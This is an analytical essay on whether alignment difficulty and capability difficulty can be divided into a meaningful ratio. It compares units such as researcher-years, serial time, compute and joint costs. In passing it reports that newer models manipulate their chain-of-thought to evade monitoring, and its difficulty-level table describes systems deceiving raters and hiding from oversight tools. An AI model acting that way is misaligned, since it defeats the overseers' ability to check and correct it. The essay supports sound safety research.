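# Is there a well-defined ratio of alignment difficulty to capability difficulty?

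## The claim that alignment is harder than capability, and what a ratio needs

People who work on advanced AI often compare the difficulty of making an AI system capable with the difficulty of making it aligned, which roughly means getting it to try to do what its developers or users intend. Many of them say that alignment is harder, some say it is easier, and a few put numbers on the comparison. These comparisons assume that each problem has an amount of difficulty. If the two amounts are of the same kind, dividing the difficulty of alignment by the difficulty of capability gives a difficulty ratio, which is above 1 if alignment is harder and below 1 if it is easier. It is unclear whether such a ratio exists, because so much of the work on one problem is also work on the other.

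In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans), OpenAI wrote that it often has to make progress on safety and capabilities together, and that "it's a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". In the same paragraph, it said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. But a ratio treats the two as separate quantities, so it is unclear whether both claims can hold.

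They can, on a fairly generous reading. OpenAI's reason for rejecting the dichotomy is that safety and capability are correlated, and correlation does no harm to a ratio. Taller people tend to be heavier, and nobody has trouble dividing a person's weight by their height. The division works because weight and height are two quantities, each with its own instrument. If safety progress simply were capability progress, the ratio would sit at 1 forever and a call to raise it would make no sense. If they were distinct but nobody could tell how much of an advance belonged to which, the call would make sense and nobody could check whether OpenAI had met it. So the two claims are consistent provided that separate measures exist, and the statement doesn't name any. (Progress is also a different quantity from difficulty. A field can move slowly because its problem is hard or because hardly anyone works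 on it.)

Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the same pair of claims in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", which treats alignment and capability as one body of work. He also warned that progress in alignment that generalizes may not sufficiently outstrip progress in model intelligence, which treats them as separate things whose rates of progress can be compared.

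### What the two words mean

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries. In the sense that matters most for the ratio, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers call this intent alignment. It concerns the system's aim, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for his employer because he wrongly believes the employer likes them is still aligned. Teaching him about the employer's tastes would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

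Some researchers use "alignment" more strictly, for methods that keep working after AI systems have become far more capable than people and human organizations. A technique that makes a present-day chatbot honest and helpful hasn't yet been shown to qualify, because it can't be tested under those conditions until such systems exist.

A chess program shows how the ratio depends on the definition of alignment. Its programmers intend it to win. If alignment means doing what the programmers intend, then any change that helps the program win more games, whether a better search or a faster chip, makes it both more aligned and more capable, for the same reason. The difficulty ratio is then 1 and carries no information. If alignment means trying to do what the programmers intend, the same change adds capability but no alignment, because the old version was already trying to win, so far as a chess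 program tries to do anything. The example has no bearing on alignment in the strict sense. A program can be superhuman at chess without any representation of the computer it runs on or of the people who could switch it off, so its good behavior is no evidence about a system that represents both.

Some machine learning researchers use "alignment" in a sense that coincides with capability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three concepts that researchers in the field attach to the word. Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones, so aligning a system means making it better at tasks. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, and its competence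 is part of the danger. The third concept, Social Judiciousness, concerns whether systems in use create or worsen bad social trends.

Jha and colleagues illustrate a conflict between concepts of alignment with work that reduces hallucination, the tendency of a language model to state falsehoods fluently. This work counts as progress on alignment under Task Reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without necessarily improving its goals. People can therefore disagree about whether a piece of work belongs in the numerator with a plus or a minus sign, before anyone tries to measure it. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that some projects, such as filtering training data, can help under several of the concepts at once.

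Intent alignment separates alignment from capability more than Task Reliability does, which is a reason to prefer it here. The separation isn't complete, because an assistant needs some minimum capability before alignment means anything. If it can't recognize its employer or understand a request, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is trying to do what the employer wants.

### How the two kinds of work become entangled

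Alignment and capability are entangled when work on one changes the other, or when work on capability changes the effort needed to achieve alignment. Entanglement has three sources: training that serves both goals, the use of capable models for alignment work, and alignment requirements that change with capability.

The standard example of training that serves both goals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. People compare its outputs and say which they prefer, and the developers use those judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a given output. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to Pachocki, an AI system now usually does the rating, against a preference model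 or a written specification.

OpenAI's 2023 statement cited the shift from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of more aligned and steerable models. Pachocki describes RLHF as key to training early AI assistants, meaning that it helped turn text predictors into products. How much RLHF increases or reduces capability has to be measured. Whatever the result, the same training run improved alignment and helped make a usable product, so it is unclear how to divide its effort between the two sides of the ratio.

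Capable models are also tools for alignment research. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It planned to use AI first to help people evaluate and monitor more complex systems, and in the longer term to develop better alignment techniques. By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing that an automated AI researcher can also work as an automated alignment researcher. If so, spending on capability may reduce how much a company later needs to spend on alignment.

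The work that alignment requires also changes as systems improve. The 2023 statement predicted that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques, along with tests to reveal when the old ones were failing. One reason, according to Pachocki, is that smarter systems work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training, so the values instilled in training may not carry over. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, is an example of how the work changes. By his account, advances in reasoning models made it possible, but later advances are eroding it, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

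*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, says that alignment difficulties may in turn be a bottleneck on capability development, because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research or deployment. Some alignment work would then be an ordinary part of building capable AI, and under a strict accounting it might count as capability work.

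### Four conditions for a definite ratio

A ratio may still be possible, but the phrase "alignment difficulty over capability difficulty" needs an operationalization, a definition of what to count or measure. To yield a definite number, the definition has to specify two end states, use a common unit on a ratio scale, and include a rule for counting work that serves both goals. It also has to give the same result whatever the order of the work, or else state the order.

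Difficulty is always relative to a goal, and "aligned AI" can refer to many different end states. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes many of them. His minimum is avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Beyond that minimum, he distinguishes several outcomes and several stricter standards.

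| End state | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents |
| Handling it | Developers build them without a loss of control, but cannot safely draw out their main useful capabilities |
| Solving it | Developers build them without a loss of control, and can safely draw out those capabilities |
| Safety at all scales | Developers can go on safely to the most powerful agents that are physically possible |
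| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping up with extremely incautious rivals |
| Permanent safety | The world is secure against loss of control from then on |

The choice of row can settle the answer before any evidence comes in. Humanity is currently "avoiding" the problem, as Carlsmith notes, and this has required no alignment breakthrough, whereas "solving" it includes building superintelligent agents. If the numerator is all the effort needed to solve the problem, and the denominator is the effort needed to build the same agents without regard to safety, the ratio is at least 1 whatever the engineering turns out to be like, because the easiest way to solve the problem can't take less effort than the easiest way to build the agents. Subtracting the effort of building the agents from the numerator makes the answer less trivial, but that is a different definition and will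 give a different number.

The denominator has the same problem in a milder form. Jha and colleagues cite a DeepMind classification in which a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also cite an OpenAI charter that sets the bar at systems better than humans at most economically valuable work. Carlsmith's superintelligence is far better than any expert at nearly every cognitive task. Anyone who compares aligning Carlsmith's superintelligence with building DeepMind's "competent" AGI will find alignment harder, and much of the gap will come from the difference in capability between the two systems.

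Another argument is that the two end states differ in kind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make the system do, even under deliberate pressure. A benchmark score of 99.9% supports a capability claim, but someone assessing a safety claim learns more from the 0.1% of cases that failed.

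Jha and colleagues make a related point using logic. Let D(a) mean that the AI system performs action a, and W(a) that its developers want it to. Then "everything it does is wanted", or D(a) → W(a) for every a, is equivalent to "it does nothing unwanted", or not-W(a) → not-D(a) for every a. In practice, though, a tester has a short list of checks for whether the system performs some fixed task, but no such list for whether it avoids every way of going wrong.

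This asymmetry probably damages the ratio less than it first seems to. A capability claim can take the same demanding form, such as "this car never crashes", so the asymmetry lies in the goals that the two fields usually set themselves. But an alignment end state does need a tolerance that specifies how rare failures must be, under what pressure, and with what confidence, because no finite amount of testing can establish that a system will never fail.

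With the destinations fixed, the two difficulties need a common unit on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal steps. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit lack a true zero, so their ratios depend on the scale. 20 °C looks twice as warm as 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. In symbols, if A is the difficulty of alignment and C the difficulty of capability, changing the unit multiplies both by some constant k, and kA/kC is still A/C. Moving the zero adds some b to both, and (A + b)/(C + b) generally doesn't equal A/C. An ordinal scale, which only ranks things, can support "harder" but never "twice as hard". Money or hours would work as the common unit. A benchmark score for capability and a rate of bad behavior for alignment don't give a valid ratio, because they are in different units.

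If difficulty is measured in money, entanglement makes the ratio depend on how joint costs are assigned. A joint cost is a single expense that serves both alignment and capability. Suppose a developer spends 60 units on work that helps only capability, 10 on work that helps only alignment, and 30 on training that helps both. These figures are invented. If the joint cost is charged to capability, the ratio of alignment to capability spending is 10/90, or about 0.11. If it is charged to alignment, the ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, which is six times as large. Even complete spending records wouldn't determine which ratio is right, so the definition of the ratio must specify how to assign joint costs.

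Order matters because the effort one goal takes may depend on how far work on the other has gone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability takes 100 units of effort either way, and that alignment takes 50 if researchers attempt it with today's models but 20 if they wait for better ones to help. The ratio is 0.5 if they start now and 0.2 if they wait. Waiting could equally increase the effort alignment takes, if the added difficulty of aligning stronger models outweighs the help they provide. A definition can deal with this by fixing a schedule, but the ratio then applies only to that schedule.

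### Undefined and unknown

A ratio that fails one of these conditions is undefined, which is different from having a value that nobody knows. People who argue about alignment difficulty often confuse the two.

The length of a coastline is a helpful comparison because it depends on the ruler. Surveyors with a shorter ruler follow more of the inlets and get a larger figure. If they agree on a one-kilometer ruler, and on rules for where to start and how to lay it down, every coast has a definite length, even one that nobody has surveyed. More surveying can't settle the length until the ruler is fixed, but after that it is the only way to find it.

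One way to tell an undefined ratio from an unknown one is to imagine two people who know every relevant fact, including what every possible AI project would have cost and how it would have turned out. If they could still give different ratios without either making a mistake, they are using different definitions and the ratio is undefined. If they would have to agree, the ratio was merely unknown. By this test, the ratio for the budget above is undefined until somebody adds a rule for the joint 30 units.

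Even a well-defined ratio may stay unknown for a long time, because its numerator is the difficulty of alignment, and no one has finished that work. Pachocki thought in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Estimates of the ratio will therefore rest on judgment. When two estimates differ, it is worth checking whether the people who made them disagree about how hard the problems are or define the ratio differently.

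### What people use the ratio for

People usually compare the difficulty of alignment and capability to support a decision, such as how to allocate effort. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that the world had roughly 300 capabilities researchers for every AGI safety researcher. It counted about 7 researchers on the scalable alignment team at OpenAI, which then had about 400 people. The worldwide ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers was therefore about 1/300. This is a meaningful ratio of effort, but it doesn't directly measure difficulty. If alignment lags, the reason might be that the problem is hard or that 300 times as many people work on capabilities. Even a known difficulty ratio wouldn't be enough for a funder to decide where to add the next researcher, because that depends on how much one more person would contribute in each field.

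Forecasters want to know whether alignment will be ready in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares a safety range, which technical safety research extends, with a capability frontier, which AI research in general pushes outward. A forecast depends on when each will reach a given point, so a difficulty ratio would help only when combined with facts about how many people work on safety and on capabilities, and how quickly they can make progress.

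Some argue that if alignment is much harder than capability, capability work should slow down to let alignment catch up. *Against racing to AGI* adds that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at any given level for safety work before stronger ones replace them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gives the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He writes that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities, and that where developers can't meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, the bars should take priority. To apply that rule, a developer has to know what the bars are and whether a system meets them, but doesn't need a ratio of alignment difficulty to capability difficulty.

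## Units of difficulty: levels, researcher-years, serial time and compute

A ratio of alignment difficulty to capability difficulty requires measuring both in the same unit. Researchers have measured the difficulty of alignment in ranked levels, researcher-years, calendar time, the ability required of the people working on it, and computing power. The choice of unit can change which of two problems counts as harder, and some of these units don't allow division.

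### Ranked levels

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between ordinal and ratio scales in 1946, when he classified scales by how their numbers can change without losing information. An ordinal scale keeps its information under any change that preserves the order, so 1, 2, 3 carries the same information as 1, 10, 11. Dividing the last number by the middle one gives 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, and there is no basis in the ranking for choosing between them.

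*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* is a detailed ordinal scale of this kind. It ranks possible scenarios by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What is enough | What the level assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique | Even superhuman systems follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Careful RLHF | Systems need human guidance in edge cases, and it works |
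| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI systems | Human feedback alone is too thin to cover the edge cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise work that unaided people can't judge | Systems learn to deceive human raters, but better-than-human feedback removes the habit |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved | People need AI help to invent good enough oversight |
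| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal workings | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behavior |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that developers can still contain | Systems routinely defeat oversight and hide from the tools |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance | Problems appear too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Nobody can align a deep learning system |
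| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes its scale as ordinal, so level 8 is not necessarily twice as hard as level 4. It also suggests there may be large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Renumbering level 6 as 20 and level 8 as 60 (invented figures) to reflect those jumps would keep levels 4, 6 and 8 in the same order but change the ratio of level 8 to level 4 from 2 to 15.

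The levels may not rank techniques by the effort they require. A technique ranks higher if it solves every problem that the lower ones solve and some others too, so the order reflects how powerful the techniques are. Interpretability research might turn out to be easier than getting scalable oversight to work, although it ranks higher. The levels could still rank total effort, because later techniques mostly build on earlier ones, so a field that has reached level 6 has usually done the work for levels 4 and 5 as well. Level 9 is an exception, since researchers who abandon deep learning may have no use for much of the earlier work. No finite amount of effort is enough for level 10, so no ratio with level 10 in the numerator has a finite value.

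A ranking of alignment difficulty also has no natural counterpart on the capability side. DeepMind's classification of AGI, which includes the "competent" grade, is a ranking too, but it ranks something different. Level 6 on one scale therefore can't be meaningfully compared with grade 3 on the other.

The ten levels grew out of a simpler spectrum by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which runs from very easy to impossible. Olah marked points along it with well-known projects: building a steam engine, the Apollo program, and settling P versus NP, the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. His spectrum is still a ranking, but people have worked on all of these projects, so we can ask how much work has gone into each.

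### Researcher-years

A researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. It has a true zero and its units are nominally equal, so dividing one total by another makes sense. It applies to both alignment and capability, which makes it the most natural unit for the ratio.

A 2026 attempt to convert Olah's landmarks into this unit relied mostly on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from round numbers. Language models produced these estimates. The resulting totals are as follows.

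| Project | Person-years | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 | People who worked mainly on safety |
| Rocketry up to Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 | All of the engineering |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | 55 years, unsolved | Mathematicians' work on the question |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | 25 years, unfinished | Anyone who spends over a quarter of their time on it, in proportion |

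The next step in the estimate is to compare how far each field had got after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. By then, engineers had safety valves and regular boiler inspections, and physicists had worked out the first two laws of thermodynamics. The work was close to done in the 1880s, at 10,000 person-years. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945 and 27,000 around 1954, when most informed observers would have placed a Moon landing decades away or more. AI alignment looks less advanced than steam engine safety did at the same point, and somewhat more advanced than rocketry did. The estimate therefore places alignment between the two, with a guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done.

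This is a reasonable way to estimate the total for an unfinished problem. It defines the numerator of the ratio as the person-years spent so far divided by the fraction of the work that is done. With the figures above, the total lies between 18,000 (3,600 divided by 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 0.1). On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that fifteenfold range comes from uncertainty about how many person-years have already been spent.

 

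The figures for past work vary by a factor of 7.5, while the guess about progress varies by only a factor of 2. One language model estimated past work at 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another at 12,000 to 26,000. The only clear reason for the gap is that they adjusted the same staff counts upward by different amounts.

The assumed fraction matters more than that comparison suggests, because people disagree about it by far more than a factor of 2, and counting past work more carefully wouldn't settle the disagreement. Those who place alignment near P versus NP in difficulty tend to think most current work won't carry over to superintelligence. On their view the field might be 1% done, which would raise the top of the range to 2.7 million person-years, close to the Apollo figure.

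The historical totals also have problems. About two thirds of the steam engine figure is boiler inspection, which grows with the number of boilers in use, so it measures how widely people adopted steam power as well as how hard it was to make safe. The inspection figure also doesn't match its inputs. 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, but the estimate enters only 10,000 to 20,000. The inspector numbers may describe a late peak. The Apollo figure includes all the engineering, because nobody could easily separate the work of making a rocket safe from the work of making it fly. Steam engines allow that separation because they were useful for a long time while they were still exploding and killing people. A ratio of safety to capability work would therefore have a fairly clear meaning for steam engines, but the estimate covers only the safety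 work.

P versus NP shows that researcher-years don't capture everything people mean by difficulty. It sits above Apollo on Olah's spectrum, yet mathematicians have spent only about a thousandth as many person-years on it as Apollo took. Even if solving it takes ten times the work done so far, Apollo will still have taken more than fifty times as much. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* defines difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required", but these two projects rank differently on complexity and effort. Anyone who thinks P versus NP is harder must mean something other than the amount of work.

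### Headcounts

Counting the people in each field is much easier than estimating how much work remains, which may be why headcount ratios are so common. The figure of about one alignment researcher for every 300 capabilities researchers is an example. To see how it relates to difficulty, let n be the number of people working on a problem and t the number of years they will need to finish it at that staffing level. The total effort is n × t, so

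difficulty ratio = (n for alignment / n for capability) × (t for alignment / t for capability).

The difficulty ratio for the remaining work is the headcount ratio multiplied by the ratio of the times the two fields still need. The headcount ratio equals the difficulty ratio only if both fields will finish at the same time, and whether they will is usually what people want to find out. Suppose the headcount ratio is 1/300. If capability needed 10 more years and alignment 50 (invented figures), the difficulty ratio would be 1/60. If alignment needed 300 times as long as capability, the difficulty ratio would be 1.

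The headcount ratio depends heavily on whom one includes, as more recent counts show. There were an estimated 300 or so full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* puts the number of people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at 9,617 in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. The ratio of safety researchers to NeurIPS authors was therefore about 1/32 in 2022 and 1/43 in 2025. The 1/300 figure uses the same 300 safety researchers but divides by an assumed 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. Neither denominator is right, since many NeurIPS authors work on neither general capabilities nor safety, and some work on safety.

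The fall from 1/32 to 1/43 is also a good reason not to read headcounts as difficulty. On that reading, alignment became about a quarter easier relative to capability in three years because machine learning conferences grew. (The two safety counts use different lists of organizations, so even the trend in staffing is uncertain.)

Inside companies, safety staff are hard to count separately from capability staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources in early 2026. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in 30. "Safety" here includes security and protecting users' mental health, so it is broader than alignment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the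 estimates were too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic also objected that safety was embedded across all its key teams. If so, the number of safety staff depends on how one counts engineers whose work serves both safety and capabilities.

### Serial time

Two problems can take the same number of researcher-years but very different amounts of calendar time, because in some research each step depends on the one before. Serial time is the calendar time that adding people or machines can't shorten.

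Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, uses a toy model to make this point. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that one person can finish in 5 years, and all of these pieces can be worked on at once. The other 100 split into four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed them up. With 184 people, one for each piece, the 5-year pieces are done after 5 years but the whole project takes 25, the same as it would with 10,000 people.

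The model describes only alignment, so a ratio needs a second problem for comparison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability also takes 1,000 person-years, but splits entirely into 5-year pieces that can be done in parallel. The time each problem takes is then roughly the total work divided by the number of people, or the length of the longest piece, whichever is larger.

| People on each problem | Years for alignment | Years for capability | Ratio of years |
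|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio in researcher-years is 1 in every row. In calendar time, it rises from 1 to 5 as both fields hire, then stays there because neither problem can be solved any faster. So how much longer alignment takes depends on how many people work on each problem. The limit of 5 is fixed, because it compares the shortest times in which the two problems could be solved with unlimited staff. Minimum serial time is therefore a legitimate unit for the ratio, with a true zero and equal steps.

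The difference between serial time and researcher-years matters most to people who worry about deadlines. In Soares's model, if AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it forward by 2 years leaves only 24 years for pieces of alignment work that need 25 years of serial time. Alignment would then not be solved in time, even if the same discovery completed all 900 person-years of the other work. Soares uses this example to reject the view that research is worthwhile whenever it advances alignment more than capability.

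Researcher-years also don't show how much effort is wasted. The 900 person-years in the model are years of useful work. If only a tenth of researchers approach the problem correctly, and only half the time, producing them takes 1,800 people 10 years, or 18,000 person-years on the payroll. An estimate based on staffing records would give 18,000, while one based on the structure of the problem would give 900. A ratio that used payroll years for one field and useful years for the other would be off by a factor of 20.

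Researchers disagree about whether alignment contains long serial pieces. Soares points to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also argues that fields often advance when a new generation grows up with flawed concepts and replaces them. Critics reply that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Defenders of the model answer that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem.

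Both sides could be right about different levels of the ten-level scale. If scalable oversight is enough, much of the work consists of experiments that many teams can run at once. If alignment requires a theory of how AI systems generalize before anyone builds dangerous ones, a few long chains of thought may determine how long the work takes. The minimum serial time is therefore defined, but its value is unknown.

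### The ability a problem demands

Some alignment researchers think that their problem is harder because it takes a cleverer person to make any progress on it. Their main reason is that a capabilities researcher can see whether a model's score on a task has gone up, while an alignment researcher has no comparable way to tell whether a system will keep pursuing the same goal as it becomes much smarter. On this view, extra resources also seem to speed up capability research while doing little for alignment, as one would expect if few of the people hired with them can contribute.

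In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepted that alignment probably requires a higher threshold of ability, but argued that this says little about how hard it is for society. The work of Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably demanded more intelligence than helping to invent a decent steam engine or rocket. But steam engines and rockets took far more hours of work, and probably more frustration and personal risk. A society could therefore find them harder to produce, even though each contributor needed less talent. The person who had argued for the threshold agreed, and guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

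The reply seems right, and the serial-time model helps show why. A threshold of ability is a limit on how many people can do the work, not an amount of work. If a problem takes 1,000 person-years and only 10 people alive can contribute, it will take 100 years, even if it divides perfectly into small pieces. If 1,000 people can contribute, the same problem could take a few years. Raising the threshold therefore makes the problem take longer without changing how many useful researcher-years it needs.

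Ability scores can't serve as the unit either. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100 by convention, so a threshold of 150 isn't 1.2 times as demanding as one of 125 in any useful sense. A more promising approach is to weight each researcher-year by what it would cost to hire someone able to do the work. This measures scarcity in money, which has a true zero, unlike IQ. But salaries reflect demand as well as talent, and companies compete hardest for people who can improve their products. The cost of hiring an alignment researcher would therefore depend partly on how much money there is in capability work.

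### Agent labor and compute

Researcher-years used to be clearer than most other units because people agreed on what counted as a researcher. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have made this less clear. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents' total running time was lower than its people's total working time.

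An agent-workday here is eight hours of an agent running, so it measures time rather than output. In that time, an agent might finish what would take a person a week, or it might pursue a dead end. The researcher count is also imprecise, because OpenAI includes everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

There are at least three ways to count a researcher-year under these conditions. The first counts only the humans, so 100 people working for a year are 100 researcher-years whatever tools they use. The second adds the agents' running time, which would give 410 at the August rate. The third counts agent work by how long a person would have taken to do it. OpenAI uses this last measure to sort tasks by difficulty, but not to compute a total.

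The choice affects the ratio if the two fields use agents to different degrees. Suppose alignment and capability each take 100 human years, with 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in capability research but only 1 in alignment research. The alignment figure and the equal human totals are invented. The ratio is 1 if we count only human time, but 200/410, or about 0.49, if we add agent time. Alignment then looks about half as hard because its researchers got less help from agents, which could easily be a sign that its tasks are harder.

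Adding the two kinds of labor also assumes that one can replace the other. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. An hour of human judgment may therefore be worth far more than an hour of agent time, and the amount of human judgment available may limit how much agent time is useful.

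Money again offers a way to combine them. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI output a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. But those prices aren't OpenAI's own costs, and prices for a given level of AI performance can change quickly. Comparing alignment work done in 2026 with capability work done in 2028 would therefore require something like an inflation adjustment for machine labor.

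Compute avoids some of these problems, since a company can measure the chip-hours it spends on each job, including RLHF runs. But chip-hours leave out nearly all human thinking. If alignment is at level 8 of the ten-level scale, where the answer is a theory, it might require decades of thought and almost no computation. The ratio measured in compute would then be close to 0, making alignment look trivially easy.

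Compute figures also depend on what happens to the chips that a safety measure frees up. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models made up for about 85% of the fall. These were security restrictions rather than alignment work, but they show how hard it is to measure the burden of a safety precaution in compute. The loss was 59% of the Astra allocation counting Astra alone, or about 9% after subtracting the compute that moved to other models. The smaller figure probably understates the loss, because OpenAI presumably had a reason to prioritize the Astra work.

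### Effective serial speed

A unit that covers labor, compute and calendar time together would avoid many of these choices. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests one in an appendix, called effective serial speed. This is a developer's rate of progress toward its goals, relative to the rate it would achieve if it completely ignored the risk of its own AI's misaligned actions causing a catastrophe. For example, a safety measure might reduce progress as much as slowing all of the developer's labor and compute by 20% would.

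This leads to a simple ratio. Suppose that a project would take T years if the developer ignored the risk, and that alignment measures reduce its speed by a fraction s. The project now takes T/(1 − s) years. The time that alignment adds, divided by the time that capability alone would take, is

(T/(1 − s) − T) / T = s/(1 − s).

A 20% slowdown turns a 10-year project into a 12.5-year one, which gives a ratio of 0.25. If the slowdown is constant, the ratio doesn't depend on the project's length. The ratio is 0 with no slowdown and 1 with a 50% slowdown.

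In the serial-time model, slowing everyone's work by 20% can delay alignment more than losing 20% of the staff. A project with 200 people that loses 40 of them still finishes alignment in 25 years, because the remaining 160 are more than enough. If everyone works at 80% of their former speed, the long pieces take 31 years. This is why the definition refers to serial speed, and why the number of staff a safety measure takes up doesn't translate directly into the unit.

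Real safety measures rarely take up equal shares of labor and compute, so using the unit requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose a measure takes up 30% of researchers' time and 5% of the compute. Expressing this as a single slowdown requires knowing how research speed depends on each. A common simplification in economics makes speed proportional to L^a × C^(1 − a), where L and C are the shares of labor and compute that remain, and a is the weight of labor. With a weight of 0.8, the measure slows the developer by 26%, and the ratio is 0.34. With a weight of 0.2, the slowdown is 11% and the ratio is 0.12. These inputs are invented, but the ratio for the same measure can differ by almost a factor of three depending on the weight.

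The weight is an empirical question, so it leaves the ratio unknown rather than undefined, provided the two resources trade off stably, which they may not. OpenAI says that compute already limits its research progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If compute were a developer's only bottleneck, taking 30% of its researchers' time would not slow it down, and the slowdown in the example would be 5%. A ratio measured in effective serial speed in 2026 could therefore change by 2028 even if the safety measures and the systems stayed the same.

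Effective serial speed also measures only how much safety work slows a developer, not how much safety the developer gets. Two developers might each slow down by 20%, but only one might keep its systems under control. Redwood Research notes that anyone who defines usefulness this way needs a separate model of how changes in speed affect risk. To use this unit in the difficulty ratio, we have to fix the standard of alignment first and then measure the slowdown needed to meet it. Because the unit covers only one developer, it also leaves out work done by others. If university researchers spent thirty years on a theory that a company could apply in an afternoon, the company's slowdown would be close to zero.

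## Dividing the cost of work that serves both

Measuring the total cost of an AI project in a unit such as money or researcher-years doesn't show how much of that cost belongs to alignment. The cost of an RLHF run, for example, could go in the numerator of the difficulty ratio, in the denominator, or partly in each. Economists have written about this kind of problem since the nineteenth century, and biologists faced a version of it when they asked how much of a trait comes from genes.

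### Wool and mutton

A farmer who keeps sheep gets wool and mutton from the same animals, so the cost of feeding them covers both. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, called this a joint cost of production. His purest example was a gasworks, which makes gas and coke from the same coal. Making either one alone would cost as much as making both. Mill concluded that the cost of production determines only the sum of the two prices, and that demand determines how much each contributes. If coke goes unsold, its price falls, and the price of gas rises until both products sell and together cover the cost.

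Demand would be a poor guide to difficulty. The economist Alfred Marshall gives an example in *Principles of Economics*. Australia's wool-producing districts once exported their wool but had to eat the mutton at home, where there was little demand for it, so the price of wool had to cover almost the whole cost of the sheep. Later, producers began preserving meat for export, and the price of mutton rose. On Mill's rule, mutton now bore more of the cost, although sheep were no harder to raise than before.

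Similarly, if customers started to pay extra for well-aligned AI models, Mill's rule would move part of the cost of RLHF from capability to alignment, even if the training run stayed the same. It's also unclear how to apply the rule today, because customers buy a single product with no separate price for its alignment.

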